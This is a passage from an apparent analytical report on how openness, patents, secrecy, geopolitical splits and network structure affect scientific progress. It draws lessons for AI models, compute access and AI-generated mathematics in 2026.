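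Sampat and Williams dealt with selection partly by comparing genes in granted applications with genes in rejected ones. They also used the fact that some patent examiners are stricter than others, and that applicants do not choose their examiner. Suppose lenient examiners grant 80% of applications and strict ones 60%. If a patent cut later research by 25%, genes assigned to lenient examiners should attract about 6% less research than genes assigned to strict ones. With both approaches, they found that gene patents had no quantitatively important effect on later research, on average. This counts against the fear that gene patents had created an anticommons.

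The average effect could be small even if a few patents did serious damage. The comparison also leaves out the patent system's effect on disclosure, because failed applicants had often disclosed their sequences too. It shows that granting a patent made little difference to research once someone had applied for it, but not what would happen if nobody could patent genes.

One likely reason for the contrast with Celera is that a patent has to disclose the invention. Anyone can read a published patent and copy the sequence without signing anything. To enforce the patent, the holder has to notice the infringement and sue, which is seldom worthwhile against an academic. Celera also let people see its data, but only after they accepted terms that barred them from passing the data on or adding it to a public database.

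However, DuPont's restrictions rested on patents, and research grew when it eased them. DuPont enforced its rights and could make the mice themselves hard to obtain, whereas the University of Utah had a patent but did not enforce it against academics. The most important factor seems to be whether an owner can and does withhold the input itself. In surveys that Williams cites, biomedical researchers changed their projects when they could not get materials, data or software, which supports this view. It is still an inference, because none of these studies compared a patent with a contract covering the same input.

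A company that keeps its AI model on its own servers can withhold it without a patent, so Celera and DuPont are the closer precedents. The gene-patent study is a better guide to patents on discoveries made with AI, as long as those discoveries are easy to use once described.

### Races that lower quality

Open science also has drawbacks, and one comes from rewarding whoever publishes first. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein (2025) measured it in *Race to the Bottom* using the Protein Data Bank, which has standard measures of how accurately scientists have worked out each protein's structure. They estimated how important each structure looked before anyone had solved it. The most promising structures attracted more competitors, and scientists solved them faster but less accurately.

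Hill and Stein tested whether promising protein structures were of poorer quality simply because important proteins are harder to study. They looked at research groups whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publishing first. The link between promise and poor quality was weaker in these groups' work, which suggests that racing caused much of the problem.

In another paper, *Scooped!* (2025), Hill and Stein found that papers that lost such a race received only about 20% fewer citations. Even that loss can be enough to make teams rush. Suppose another month of work would raise a paper's value from 100 to 105, and being beaten would reduce its value by 20%. If there is a 10% chance that a rival publishes during that month, waiting is worth 102.9 on average, so the team should keep working. If the chance is 40%, waiting is worth only 96.6, so it should publish now. When the winner takes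 everything, as with a patent, even a 10% risk lowers the value of waiting to 94.5, so waiting is a bad choice.

AI could make rushing worse by letting more teams attempt the same problem and finish sooner. Formal proofs should limit the damage in mathematics, but in biology a hurried result may mislead other researchers for years. Secrecy does not prevent rushing, because companies also race each other for patents and customers. Paying some groups for accurate and complete data, regardless of who publishes first, would address the problem more directly.

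### What carries over to AI models and compute

Celera's experience suggests that free university accounts would not solve all the problems of keeping an AI model closed. Scientists also need to know whether they may share a model's outputs, train other models on them or sell what they discover. On most of the estimates given earlier, open-weight models trail closed ones by roughly four to ten months, which is less time than Celera held most of its genes. But scientists needed the human genome only once, whereas every new generation of AI models starts another delay. Researchers who rely on open models could therefore stay several months behind indefinitely.

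The gains in variety are less certain to carry over to AI. With the mice and the satellite images, new researchers asked new questions. If a thousand laboratories let copies of the same open model choose their projects, they may ask much the same questions. The gain in variety should be larger where local researchers decide what to study and use AI to carry out the work.

The findings carry over least well to compute, which users have to divide. If ten teams share 1,000 chips, each gets 100, but with 100 teams, each gets only 10. No team can then run a project that needs 50 chips at once unless the teams take turns. Mice fall between data and compute, since a laboratory can breed more of them for a modest fee. Removing legal restrictions was enough to make mice widely available, but it cannot add capacity to a crowded cluster.

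Most of these studies also begin after someone has created the input. Williams (2017), in *How Do Patents Affect Research Investments?*, separates the effect of patents on whether a technology is created from their effect on later research, because evidence about one does not settle the other. Suppose an open input would lead to 100 later papers and a restricted one to 75. If a company is certain to create the input when promised restrictions, openness produces more papers on average only if the chance of someone creating it without that promise is above 75%. For the human genome, which governments were already paying to sequence, that chance was close to 100%. For an AI model that costs a billion dollars to train, it is probably much lower unless a government or a company with other income pays.

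A public buyout could preserve some of the incentive to build a model while ending the restrictions sooner. The owner would keep the income from its early lead, and a government would then pay it to release the model's parameters. The price should fall as rivals catch up, but the benefit to science of releasing the model shrinks too.

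## Historical evidence from dividing international science

A government that paid for the release of a model's parameters might still want to keep them from a rival country. The studies of genes, mice and satellite images provide little evidence of the harm this would do, because the scientists in them could otherwise work together freely. Wars, boycotts and political tension have ended that freedom several times, and economists have measured the effects.

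A division can block people, papers or tools. When it blocks people, scientists cannot study, work or meet colleagues abroad, so they cannot pass on skills that are hard to write down. When it blocks papers, datasets or model files, results arrive late or never, though someone may rediscover them. When it blocks tools, scientists may know which experiment to run but lack the instrument, material or chips to run it.

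### How the First World War split science

Before 1914, German scientists won more than 40% of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. The First World War separated scientists in Germany and the other Central powers, mainly Austria-Hungary, from those in the Allied countries. In October 1914, 93 German intellectuals signed a manifesto defending their army's conduct in Belgium. Allied scientists later organised a boycott of the Central powers' scientists, which lasted until 1926.

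Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, used date stamps from Harvard's library to measure how long journals took to arrive. Before the First World War, a German chemistry journal reached Harvard about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in 1923 it still took 100. Delays for the British journal *Nature* rose only from 10 days to 27. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914 but only seven between 1915 and 1918. No German attended the main mathematics congress in 1920 or 1924, but 106 did in 1928.

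Citations followed the same pattern. Iaria and colleagues report that the share of references going to the enemy camp's recent research fell by 85% relative to the share going to research from home. That figure combines a fall in foreign citations with a rise in domestic ones. Because the shares add up to one, the paper's yearly estimates imply that the enemy camp's share fell from about a quarter before the war to about 7% at its lowest.

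Scientists kept citing the enemy's prewar papers at normal rates, which suggests that they cited fewer of its newer papers because they had not seen them, rather than because they refused to cite enemy research. Papers from neutral countries showed no similar fall in foreign citations.

### Scientists who had relied on foreign research

Papers that cite leading research are more likely to become highly cited themselves, but Iaria and colleagues point out in a VoxEU article that this may only reflect highly productive scientists citing one another. The division of international science in 1914 gave them a natural experiment, because it reduced access to research much more in some fields than in others.

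The study followed 8,734 scientists who had university posts by 1914. For each field in each country, it measured where the *frontier research* cited before the war had come from. Its strictest definition of the frontier was the most-cited 1% of papers in a field, counting citations up to the present day. Among American biochemists, 32% of frontier citations were to work from the enemy camp, mostly Germany, compared with only 6% among American biologists. If access to frontier research matters, the biochemists' output should have fallen compared with the biologists'.

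The estimates imply that it did, on every measure.

| Yearly outcome for each scientist | Change for a field like US biochemistry, compared with US biology |
|---|---|
| Papers in leading journals | Down by about a third |
| Papers that led to a Nobel nomination | Down by 0.1 percentage points, about equal to the whole prewar chance |
| New scientific words in paper titles | Down by 0.07 standard deviations |
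| Use of those words in US patents 15 to 30 years later | Down by 0.05 standard deviations |

New words serve as a proxy for new concepts. "Magnetron", for example, first appeared in a title in 1923 and was later used more than 9,500 times in patents, including early ones for microwave ovens. The effect on patents shows that the split also slowed the use of science in technology. Output in the affected fields had not recovered by 1930, four years after the boycott ended.

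Reliance on the top 1% of foreign research led to about twice the decline that the same degree of reliance on the top 3% did, though the ratio is closer to 1.5 under the strictest statistical controls. A small number of outstanding results therefore seems to account for much of the loss. A bloc or company that published its routine findings but withheld its few best ones could still do a lot of damage. However, nobody in 1914 could have identified the top papers, because the ranking depends on a century of later citations.

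In absolute terms, output fell 5 to 15 times as much among scientists of above-median productivity as among those below the median. However, the less productive group lost a larger share of its small prewar output.

The war itself could have caused these losses. Iaria and colleagues therefore adjusted for deaths and for fighting on a country's territory, left out chemists because many had worked on weapons, and searched 6,500 obituaries for signs that the affected scientists had died in greater numbers. The main result held after these checks, and it also held within the United States, where there was no fighting.

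The output of scientists who had relied on friendly foreign countries appears to have fallen about half as much as that of scientists who had relied on the enemy's top 1%, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero or from the larger loss. The evidence that losing foreign research reduced output is therefore stronger than the evidence that the boycott was the cause. The study also cannot separate the effect of late journals from that of missed meetings.

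### Secret inventions in the Second World War

Governments can also block publication at home. During the Second World War the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, about one in 25 of those filed. The orders covered radar, cryptography, synthetic materials and much else. Inventors could not appeal, and anyone who disclosed an invention risked prison. The government cancelled almost all the orders on 30 November 1945.

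Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used that shared end date to measure the effect of longer secrecy. An application from 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one from mid-1945 stayed secret for only a few months. Officials had chosen the more important inventions for secrecy, so Gross compared secret patents with open ones of the same type and year, then checked whether the gap between them changed as the period of secrecy got shorter.

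After this adjustment, among firms without government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those from 1940. The difference came mainly from patents that other inventors filed three or four years later, and then faded. Inventors seem to have lost a generation of follow-on work without permanently forgetting the original ideas.

Secrecy had no detectable effect on citations to patents from firms with government research contracts. These firms could get permission to share inventions with trusted partners, which may have kept follow-on research going. If so, the finding supports structured access, but the contractors also had a guaranteed customer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing.

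Firms that had received many secrecy orders were also less likely to patent in the same areas after the war, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms without a government customer. Firms may have stopped inventing in those areas or only stopped applying for patents. DuPont listed almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents in its 1944 and 1946 catalogues, compared with about 10% of the terms from ordinary patents. By 1949 there was no significant difference.

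The secrecy orders seem to have worked. Words from the titles of secret patents did not become much more common in books and other patents until 1945. This shows that the inventions stayed out of print, but it doesn't show what spies learned. Gross left out patents from the atomic bomb project, which remained secret for longer.

### Books and mathematicians after the Soviet collapse

The end of communism in Europe reopened both channels. *Book Translations as Idea Flows* (2014), by Ran Abramitzky and Isabelle Sin, tracks the movement of ideas through translated books. Publishers in communist countries translated few books from Western languages during the Cold War, but many more after the Soviet Union collapsed. The increase shows that politics had been holding back demand for foreign ideas. However, translations are a broad measure that includes novels as well as textbooks, and they do not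 show how much new science followed.

Soviet mathematicians also moved to the United States, and George Borjas and Kirk Doran studied the effect on American mathematicians in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012). They compared Americans whose subjects overlapped heavily with Soviet work with those whose subjects did not. After the Soviet mathematicians arrived, Americans in the overlapping subjects published less, were more likely to move to lower-ranked universities or stop publishing, and were less likely to write an outstanding paper.

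Iaria and colleagues attribute losses of this kind to a fixed number of journal slots and faculty posts. Suppose a field has 100 posts and each holder writes two papers a year. If immigrants who each write three replace 20 of the holders, the original group's output falls by 20%, from 200 papers to 160, while the field's output rises by 10%, to 220. A researcher who counted only the original group's papers would conclude that opening the border had harmed mathematics.

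Borjas and Doran found that the newcomers roughly made up for the Americans' lost output but did not greatly increase the total. This does not contradict the 1914 study, in which Iaria and colleagues measured what scientists lose when they cannot read the best foreign work. Borjas and Doran measured what happens when the foreign scientists who produce such work compete for the same jobs. Some scientists can therefore gain from a closed border even if their field does not, which gives them a reason to support one.

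### American and Chinese science since 2016

Relations between the United States and China are an example of governments leaving most scientific contact legal but making it feel risky. Hostile rhetoric increased during the 2016 US presidential campaign. In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, which investigated suspected theft of research and brought 77 cases before it ended in 2022.

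Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, examined students, citations and output up to 2019. Using online CVs, they estimated that ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter a US doctoral programme after 2016, compared with other students. The fall was larger among students from top universities. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead, and the share who stayed in China did not increase. Ethnically Chinese graduates of US universities also became 4% less likely to take their first job in the US.

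The effects on research were uneven.

| Change after 2016, relative to a comparison group | In the United States | In China |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to the other country's research | No significant change | US share of references down by about 6.5% |
| Papers a year | Down 8–11% for ethnically Chinese researchers | No significant change for researchers who had relied on US work |
| Rate of leaving research publishing | Up 10% for ethnically Chinese researchers | Up about 8% for researchers who had relied on US work, but not statistically significant |

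The US share of references in Chinese papers fell from about 21% to just under 20%. As in the First World War, the fall was larger for recent papers in the top 1% of their field, but the overall fall was far smaller than during the war. Chinese scientists could still read American papers online, which may explain why their output held up.

Flynn and colleagues may also have underestimated the damage in China, because they compared Chinese researchers who had relied on American work with others who had relied on British work. If tension made both groups less productive, the difference between them would be smaller than the full loss.

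Flynn and colleagues think fear did more harm than formal rules in the United States. Many of the changes began before the China Initiative, and they also affected people whose names suggested they were Chinese Americans. Enrolment fell more in Republican-leaning states, and earlier research had found no increase in visa refusals that could explain the decline. The size of the effect on output is less certain. The first version of the paper put the loss at up to 6%, according to Fortune (2024), while the May 2025 revision put it at 8–11%.

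A separate study, *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024), supports the finding of harm in the United States. It examined investigations into foreign influence that the National Institutes of Health began in 2018. The working-paper version followed more than 113,000 scientists. Those who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive than those with collaborators in other foreign countries, especially when the measure of productivity included citations. The decline was greatest in fields that had depended most on the agency's funding and on US–Chinese collaboration.

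This work is less reassuring for China. SCCEI's *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, reports that both countries published less in the affected fields in 2019 and 2020 than the rest of the world did. The pandemic makes the 2020 figures harder to interpret. Still, a field-wide loss in China could appear in this comparison but not in Flynn and colleagues', which compared Chinese researchers with one another.

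Counts of papers also miss scientists who keep publishing but change subjects. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines this response.

The balance of losses may have changed since 2019. Between 2011 and 2019, Chinese work made up less than 2% of the references in American and British papers, so American scientists had little Chinese research to lose. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours diplomatic restraint, reports that China now produces almost twice the US share of the world's scientific articles. Article counts do not show which country produces the top 1% of articles. But if more frontier research moves to China, the 1914 results suggest that a split will harm American scientists more than it did between 2011 and 2019.

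### Lost colleagues and missing tools

Losing a collaborator can do harm that access to journals would not repair. Britta Glennon, who co-wrote the US–China study, told R&D World that a large body of research shows lasting damage to scientists' productivity after such a loss. The effect depends on working together, however. Star scientists raise the output of their co-authors, but several studies that Iaria and colleagues cite found no such benefit for others in the same department.

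The evidence on blocked tools is the weakest of the three. Scientists told Jia and colleagues that they had lost access to laboratories and equipment in China, according to SCCEI, but they lost research talent at the same time. None of these studies isolates the effect of losing access to equipment. This is a serious gap for AI-assisted science because current export controls mainly target chips.

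Blocking access to tools may have different effects from delaying journals. A journal that arrives 500 days late still contains all its results, but a laboratory that waits that long for a machine loses 500 days of experiments. The excluded country also has a strong reason to build its own version. If it succeeds, the block becomes less effective and the world gains another supplier, but if it fails, it may fall further behind with each new generation of equipment.

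### Gains that these comparisons could miss

A divided world might have advantages for science. Rivalry can lead governments to spend more on research, and separate groups may pursue ideas that a single community would have dropped. In some theoretical models, a community can also do better when its members communicate less.

The historical studies are badly suited to detecting a boost in funding, because difference-in-differences removes any change that affects both groups equally. Suppose two scientists each write three papers a year, and a split reduces the output of the one who relied on foreign work by a third. Together they now write five papers instead of six. If rivalry also brought enough money to raise everyone's output by half, they would write 4.5 and 3 papers, or 7.5 in total. In both cases, the scientist who relied on foreign work writes a third fewer papers than the other,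 so the method would produce the same estimate whether science as a whole had shrunk or grown.

Average output fell during the First World War and the boycott, so there is no sign of a large boost in that period, although the war itself may have hidden one. The evidence from the Second World War looks more favourable. Gross cites his work with Bhaven Sampat, which suggests that wartime research led to new firms and industries, but military spending could have had that effect without any restriction on sharing.

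Another apparent gain from conflict came from wider access to knowledge. After the First World War, the US government let American firms use German-owned patents, and Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena found that American inventors in those fields later patented more.

Whether divided scientific communities develop separate traditions is even harder to assess. Iaria and colleagues found that the titles of papers from the two camps became less alike after 1914, and they note that this was not necessarily bad for science. But by 1930 the titles were about as similar as they had been before 1914, so the separation may have been too short for lasting differences to develop. Flynn and colleagues' data cover only four years of tension.

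Soviet mathematics is a better test because it developed for decades with limited Western contact. Even so, counts of papers and citations could miss a method that proved useful 30 years later, and nobody can observe what the same mathematicians would have done in an open world. Other countries could make full use of Soviet methods only once they could read the work or hire the mathematicians. Blocs that never reopened might develop equally original traditions, but nobody outside would benefit from them.

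## Experiments and simulations on how much researchers should share

Computer simulations can compare how the same simulated scientists do in an open world and a divided one, a comparison that can't be made from the historical record. Philosophers have used simulations to study whether scientists can share too much, and psychologists and economists have tested the idea on people solving problems in groups. The worry is that a group in constant contact will settle on one answer too soon.

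### A better treatment dropped after two bad results

*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) adapts a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Scientists choose between an old method with a known success rate and a new one that may be better or worse. In each round, they use whichever method they think is better, then update their beliefs based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. They do this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Using the old method provides no evidence about the new one, so if everyone returns to the old method when the new one is actually better, nobody discovers the mistake.

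In Zollman's example, four medical researchers choose between an old treatment and a new one that is in fact better. C and D think the new one is probably better, so they test it, while A and B stay with the old one. Both tests give slightly discouraging results, each with a 40% chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. Each such result multiplies a researcher's odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. D starts at 66%, or odds of 1.94 to 1. One bad result cuts D's odds to 1.29 (56%), and a second cuts them to 0.86 (46%).

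| Researcher | Belief that the new treatment is better | After hearing both results | After hearing only from neighbours in a ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 18% | 18% |
| B | 49% | 30% | 30% |
| C | 51% | 32% | 41% |
| D | 66% | 46% | 56% |

When all four researchers hear every result, they all end up below 50% and nobody tests the better treatment again. Two misleading results occur 16% of the time. In the last column, the researchers sit in a ring in the order A, C, B, D, and each hears only from the two neighbors. D does not hear about C's bad result and keeps testing.

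D may still give up after another bad result. But if each later test has the same 60% chance of going well, there is about a 42% chance that D's good results will persuade B to start testing before D gives up. In the fully connected group, that chance is zero. If B does start testing, C, who sits next to B, will see new evidence too.

Less contact can also slow the group's learning. If C's test had gone badly and D's well, a fully connected C would have stayed at 51% and carried on. In the ring, C would have dropped to 41% and stopped.

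To see which effect is stronger on average, Zollman ran 10,000 simulations for each of several networks. Groups in a ring found the better method more often than groups in which everyone was connected, but they took much longer. The same trade-off appeared across all possible networks of three to six people. When only one person was still testing the new method, a highly connected group was almost three times as likely as a sparsely connected one to have nobody testing it in the next round. Zollman recommends limiting contact only where accuracy matters more than speed and a chain of contacts still links everyone.

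### Why the effect is narrow

In these simulations, the old method worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. Each scientist ran 1,000 trials a round, so the new method would produce one extra success on average, while chance alone would move the total by about 16 in either direction. A few unlucky rounds can easily mislead a group when the evidence is that weak.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the model with easier problems and larger groups for *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). With ten scientists and a new method that worked 51% of the time, the ring's advantage in accuracy was less than 2%. At 52.5% there was no advantage. With 100 scientists and the original 50.1%, fully connected groups were right 99.12% of the time and needed 20 rounds on average, while rings were right 100% of the time and needed 1,977. Rosenstock and colleagues never found a case in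 this model where the connected groups were more accurate. Usually the two were equally accurate and the ring was slower.

Sharing less therefore helps only small groups that have little data and are comparing two methods that are hard to tell apart. Some medical research fits this description, such as trials for a rare disease with few patients, but most research in which AI agents can run thousands of tests that each take little compute does not.

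Rosenstock and colleagues also think there are better remedies for the hard cases. A group could demand more evidence before it drops a method, or some members could keep testing both methods. For human researchers, the second remedy means asking someone to spend years on an approach they think is inferior. AI agents have no careers to lose, so whoever runs them can assign a few to the unpopular method and share the results with everyone.

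Sharing less can also be dangerous when some participants are dishonest. Rosenstock and colleagues cite simulations by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which biased agents try to sway the others towards a chosen conclusion. Well-connected groups resisted them better. In real science, the biased agent could be a company promoting its own product.

The kind of information scientists share may matter as much as the amount. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated the eighteenth-century dispute over whether burning things release a substance called phlogiston or take up oxygen. Eight simulated scientists could measure only how much gas a burning object absorbed, which both theories predicted equally well. Another eight could measure its change in mass, which distinguished the theories. All sixteen started undecided.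 When the scientists exchanged only what each theory predicted, the gas group came to favour phlogiston. When they also exchanged how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups settled on oxygen. An archive of datasets and predictions may therefore fail to change minds if it leaves out researchers' overall judgements. However, the mass group happened to be right in this simulation, and a confident group that was wrong could presumably spread its error the same way.

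### Experiments with people

Laboratory experiments have tested real people instead of simulated scientists, with conflicting results. In *Collaborative Learning in Networks* (2012), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 searched a map for the spot with the highest payoff. Members of each group shared their finds through one of eight networks. They did better than people who searched alone, and networks that spread information quickly did better than slow ones. People in the fast networks also explored more, rather than settling too soon.

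Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, found that partly separated groups had an advantage. They asked 144 students, in groups of six, to develop a cure for an imaginary virus by mixing ingredients three at a time. Certain mixtures unlocked stronger ingredients along two separate paths. Players who reached the third step on both paths could combine them and go further than either path allowed alone.

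In half of the 24 groups, everyone saw everyone else's mixtures after each of 72 turns. The other groups worked in three pairs for the first 36 turns, and after that players occasionally visited another pair for three turns.

| Groups that reached the third step | Fully connected | Partly connected |
|---|---|---|
| On path A | 50% | 91.7% |
| On path B | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| On both paths | 0% | 58.3% |

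The fully connected groups led early on, but their members quickly copied whoever was ahead, so each group followed a single path. On average, these groups had found their best mixture by turn 35. The partly connected groups overtook them once the visits began. With only 12 groups of each kind, the percentages are rough, but a gap of seven groups to none would arise by chance only about once in 200 experiments.

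Derex and Boyd point out that Mason and Watts's players could jump to any point on the map at any time, so a group stuck on a minor peak could escape in one move. In the virus game, players could reach the best mixtures only after building up both paths. This difference helps to explain the results. Much of science is more like the virus game, because a new method often depends on years of earlier work. However, the virus game made it unrealistically easy to learn from a visitor. Derex and Boyd also note that small isolated groups outside the laboratory tend to lose skills, which would make separation more harmful.

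The studies also differ in how people decide what to copy. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, simulated groups of 100 working on a problem with many good answers that could draw them away from the best one. When members copied the best solution among their contacts, groups did better in networks that spread information slowly. When they copied the most common solution, groups did better in fast networks, because following the majority already slowed the spread of each new idea. Mason and Watts's players were especially likely to copy a solution that two or three of their neighbours shared, which fits this explanation.

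*Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) reports an experiment with 16 data-science competitions. The networks that spread information more slowly produced better solutions in every trial. The software showed participants when a neighbour had a better model and offered to copy it, which would have encouraged them to copy the best.

The timing of copying also matters. *Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) simulated groups whose members could either work on solutions together or copy one another over ten rounds. Fully connected groups did better than sparsely connected ones if they worked together for at least one round before they started copying. The danger in these models seems to come mainly from early copying, which a group can avoid without removing connections between its members.

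### A programming contest with open and private code

A basic reason for keeping work private is that people may try less hard if others can use their ideas. The simulations and puzzle experiments leave this out. The field experiment in Boudreau and Lakhani's *"Open" Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse* (2015) offered real prizes. On TopCoder, a website for programming contests, 733 programmers signed up for a two-week challenge from Harvard Medical School. They had to write software that would quickly and accurately identify which gene segments made up a large number of genetic sequences.

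Boudreau and Lakhani randomly divided the programmers into three groups of equal skill. One group kept its code private and could see only the scores and rankings. In the second, everyone could read each program as soon as its author submitted it. The private group's prizes went to the five best programs, while the open group's went to the best programs and the earlier ones that the winners said they had drawn on.

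| Outcome | Private code | Open code |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers who submitted anything | 46 | 33 |
| Average hours of work | 14.1 | 10.0 |
| Submissions | 319 | 99 |
| Distinct technical approaches | 27 | 19 |
| Median score (out of 100) | 13 | 11 |
| Score needed to be in the top tenth | 47 | 94 |
| Best score | 71 | 100 |

Open code reduced effort, as economic theory predicts, but led to a much better best program. By these figures, the open group spent about 330 hours in total and the private group about 650. Of the 33 people who submitted open code, 30 had looked at others' programs, averaging 34 each. Reading other people's work seems to have more than made up for the lost effort, at least near the top, but the typical programmer gained nothing.

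The evidence that openness narrowed the search is weaker. The open group tried fewer approaches than the private group, but it also made less than a third as many submissions, and fewer submissions usually mean fewer approaches. Per submission, it tried more than twice as many approaches. The open group's lower effort is also hard to attribute to openness alone, because its top prizes were smaller.

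The experiment's largest weakness is that it had only one group of each kind. If one exceptional programmer had been in the private group instead, the best scores might have been quite different. Boudreau and Lakhani say the third group, which kept its code private in the first week and opened it in the second, supports their main findings.

The problem also had a score that a computer could calculate immediately, so everyone knew whose code was worth reading. In its summary of the experiment, Innovation Growth Lab suggests sharing work in progress when an effective solution is already known and waiting until the end when none exists. Few biological findings can be scored instantly, so early sharing could spread mistakes as easily as improvements.

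### AI agents that read each other's reports

AI agents allow experiments on how sharing affects research itself. Samuel Schmidgall and Michael Moor's *AgentRxiv* (2025) gave automated "laboratories" of language-model agents a shared server for their research reports. The agents had to find better ways of prompting a small model, GPT-4o mini, to solve 500 competition mathematics problems. The model's starting accuracy was 70.2%. Agents that could not read earlier reports raised it to about 74%. A laboratory that could read its own earlier reports reached 78.2%, and three laboratories that shared theirs reached 79.8%.

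Most of the gain came from keeping a record. Exchange between laboratories added 1.6 percentage points, or eight more correct answers out of 500, which could easily be luck. The agents also picked their best methods using the same 500 problems, which tends to inflate the scores, although the best method also helped on other tests. The experiment supports some exchange over none. It did not vary the number of links between laboratories, so it cannot show whether they would have done better with less contact.

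The three laboratories also ran on the same base model with the same setup, and copies of a model are likely to start with the same hunches. If all four researchers in Zollman's example had started with B's belief of 49%, none of them would have tested the new treatment, however they were connected. The better treatment survived in the ring only because D was more hopeful than the rest.

The virus game shows the same problem. If three separate pairs are each equally likely to take path A or path B, all three will take the same path 25% of the time, as they did in three of Derex and Boyd's 12 partly connected groups. If the pairs were copies of a model that chose path A 90% of the time, all three would take the same path 73% of the time. Keeping them apart would then help very little, because they would have nothing different to exchange when they met.

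Telling copies of a model to disagree may not help much. *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (2026) reviews evidence that agents assigned different personalities often drift back to their model's own position, and that their answers can grow more alike in meaning while the wording stays varied. In its own experiments, which added dissent to groups of language models, temporary disagreement helped groups built on GPT-4o mini, as the work on human groups suggests it should. It helped groups built on Gemini 2.5 Flash only when the agents also revised their conclusions. Both models are far weaker than those of late 2026, so the details may not apply to newer models. Still, anyone who wants variety from a team of agents should check whether their conclusions differ, not just their wording. Using models from several developers may help, unless those models have all learned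 the same habits from the same data.

### Scientists who use AI study a narrower range of topics

Human scientists may already have begun to narrow their focus. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, analysed 41.3 million research papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received almost five times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects more than a year earlier. But AI-assisted research covered a range of topics about 4.6% narrower, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less.

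One likely reason is that AI works best where data are plentiful, so it draws people towards established questions. Each scientist can gain from moving to those questions even if science as a whole would do better with more people working on others.

The study is observational, so it cannot show that AI caused these differences. Ambitious scientists with large budgets may be quicker to adopt AI and would have published more anyway. Good data may also attract both AI and many researchers to a field. Many of the papers predate chatbots, and nearly all describe people using AI as a tool, so the estimates are weak evidence about AI scientists that choose their own questions. The 4.6% fall is also small compared with the threefold difference in output.

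Tomašev and colleagues, who cite this study among their concerns, argue that large numbers of AI scientists will need some coordination to avoid duplicating work and to keep their projects diverse. This coordination could include sharing plans as well as results, because a laboratory that knows 50 others are already on path A has a reason to try path B.

### When to separate groups and when to connect them

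In several simulations, the best amount of contact was between none and complete. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, concluded that populations accumulate the most knowledge at intermediate levels of fragmentation. But the best level depends on what one measures. In the simulations of *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* (2025), adding links always raised a population's highest level of development and always reduced the number of different innovations. Only the average payoff was highest at an intermediate number of links. A funder who wants one excellent solution should therefore choose a more connected network than a funder who wants many starting points for later work.

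The contest suggests sharing work in progress when solutions can be checked quickly and reliably. For open-ended problems, the virus game suggests letting a few groups work separately for a while and then exchange what they have found. A public archive could arrange this by funding several teams and setting a date for them all to release their work. A company could do it by splitting its own agents into teams. Working separately duplicates some effort, which is small when agents only have to think but large when every team needs its own clinical trial.

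These designs mostly leave out money. Except in the programming contest, sharing cost participants little, and no participant had to recover the cost of a laboratory or a training run. The designs also leave out secrecy, since players in the virus game could not hide mixtures from visitors.

The experiments also leave out power, because the experimenter decides who is connected to whom and nobody can change it. Links in most of these networks run both ways, and none of the experiments tested what happens when a company learns from the laboratories that use its agents but releases little of its own work.

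The results therefore do not support rival blocs. Derex and Boyd's separated pairs did well because the experimenters made them meet, whereas scientists divided by the boycott that followed the First World War had to wait for governments and scientific societies to end it. Until the visits began, the separated pairs scored lower than the fully connected groups, and blocs that never reopened would stay at that stage.

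## Company control observed: AI-generated mathematics in 2026

In the experiments on sharing, the experimenter decided who could read whose work. AI companies made many such decisions about mathematics in 2026, and mathematicians publicly argued back. Mathematics is the most developed case so far of discovery inside companies, largely because a model can work on a theorem without a laboratory.

The disputes were about four powers that a company with the strongest model can hold: choosing the problems, deciding who uses the model, deciding when to release results, and choosing who explains them. It can give up any one of these and keep the rest.

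### The Leiden Declaration and the Navier–Stokes result

Mathematicians began to organise before the largest results arrived. In September 2025, about 60 people from 10 countries met in Leiden, the Netherlands, to discuss the automation of mathematics. A smaller working group then wrote the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which came out on 2 June. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

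The working group held that a proof should explain why a claim is true, that named people should be responsible for it, and that nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to follow it. It feared that companies would announce results in press releases without a paper, that models would reuse published ideas without citing them, and that researchers would shift towards questions AI handles well. It asked mathematicians to disclose the AI tools they use and to consider using tools no company owns, even if results come more slowly. It also asked governments to invest in public computing, and mathematical organisations and nonprofit funders to support research laboratories independent of industry. It could do little about the companies themselves. As Alper and colleagues observed, mathematicians have a recognised voice in universities and public policy but no comparable role in corporate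 decisions.

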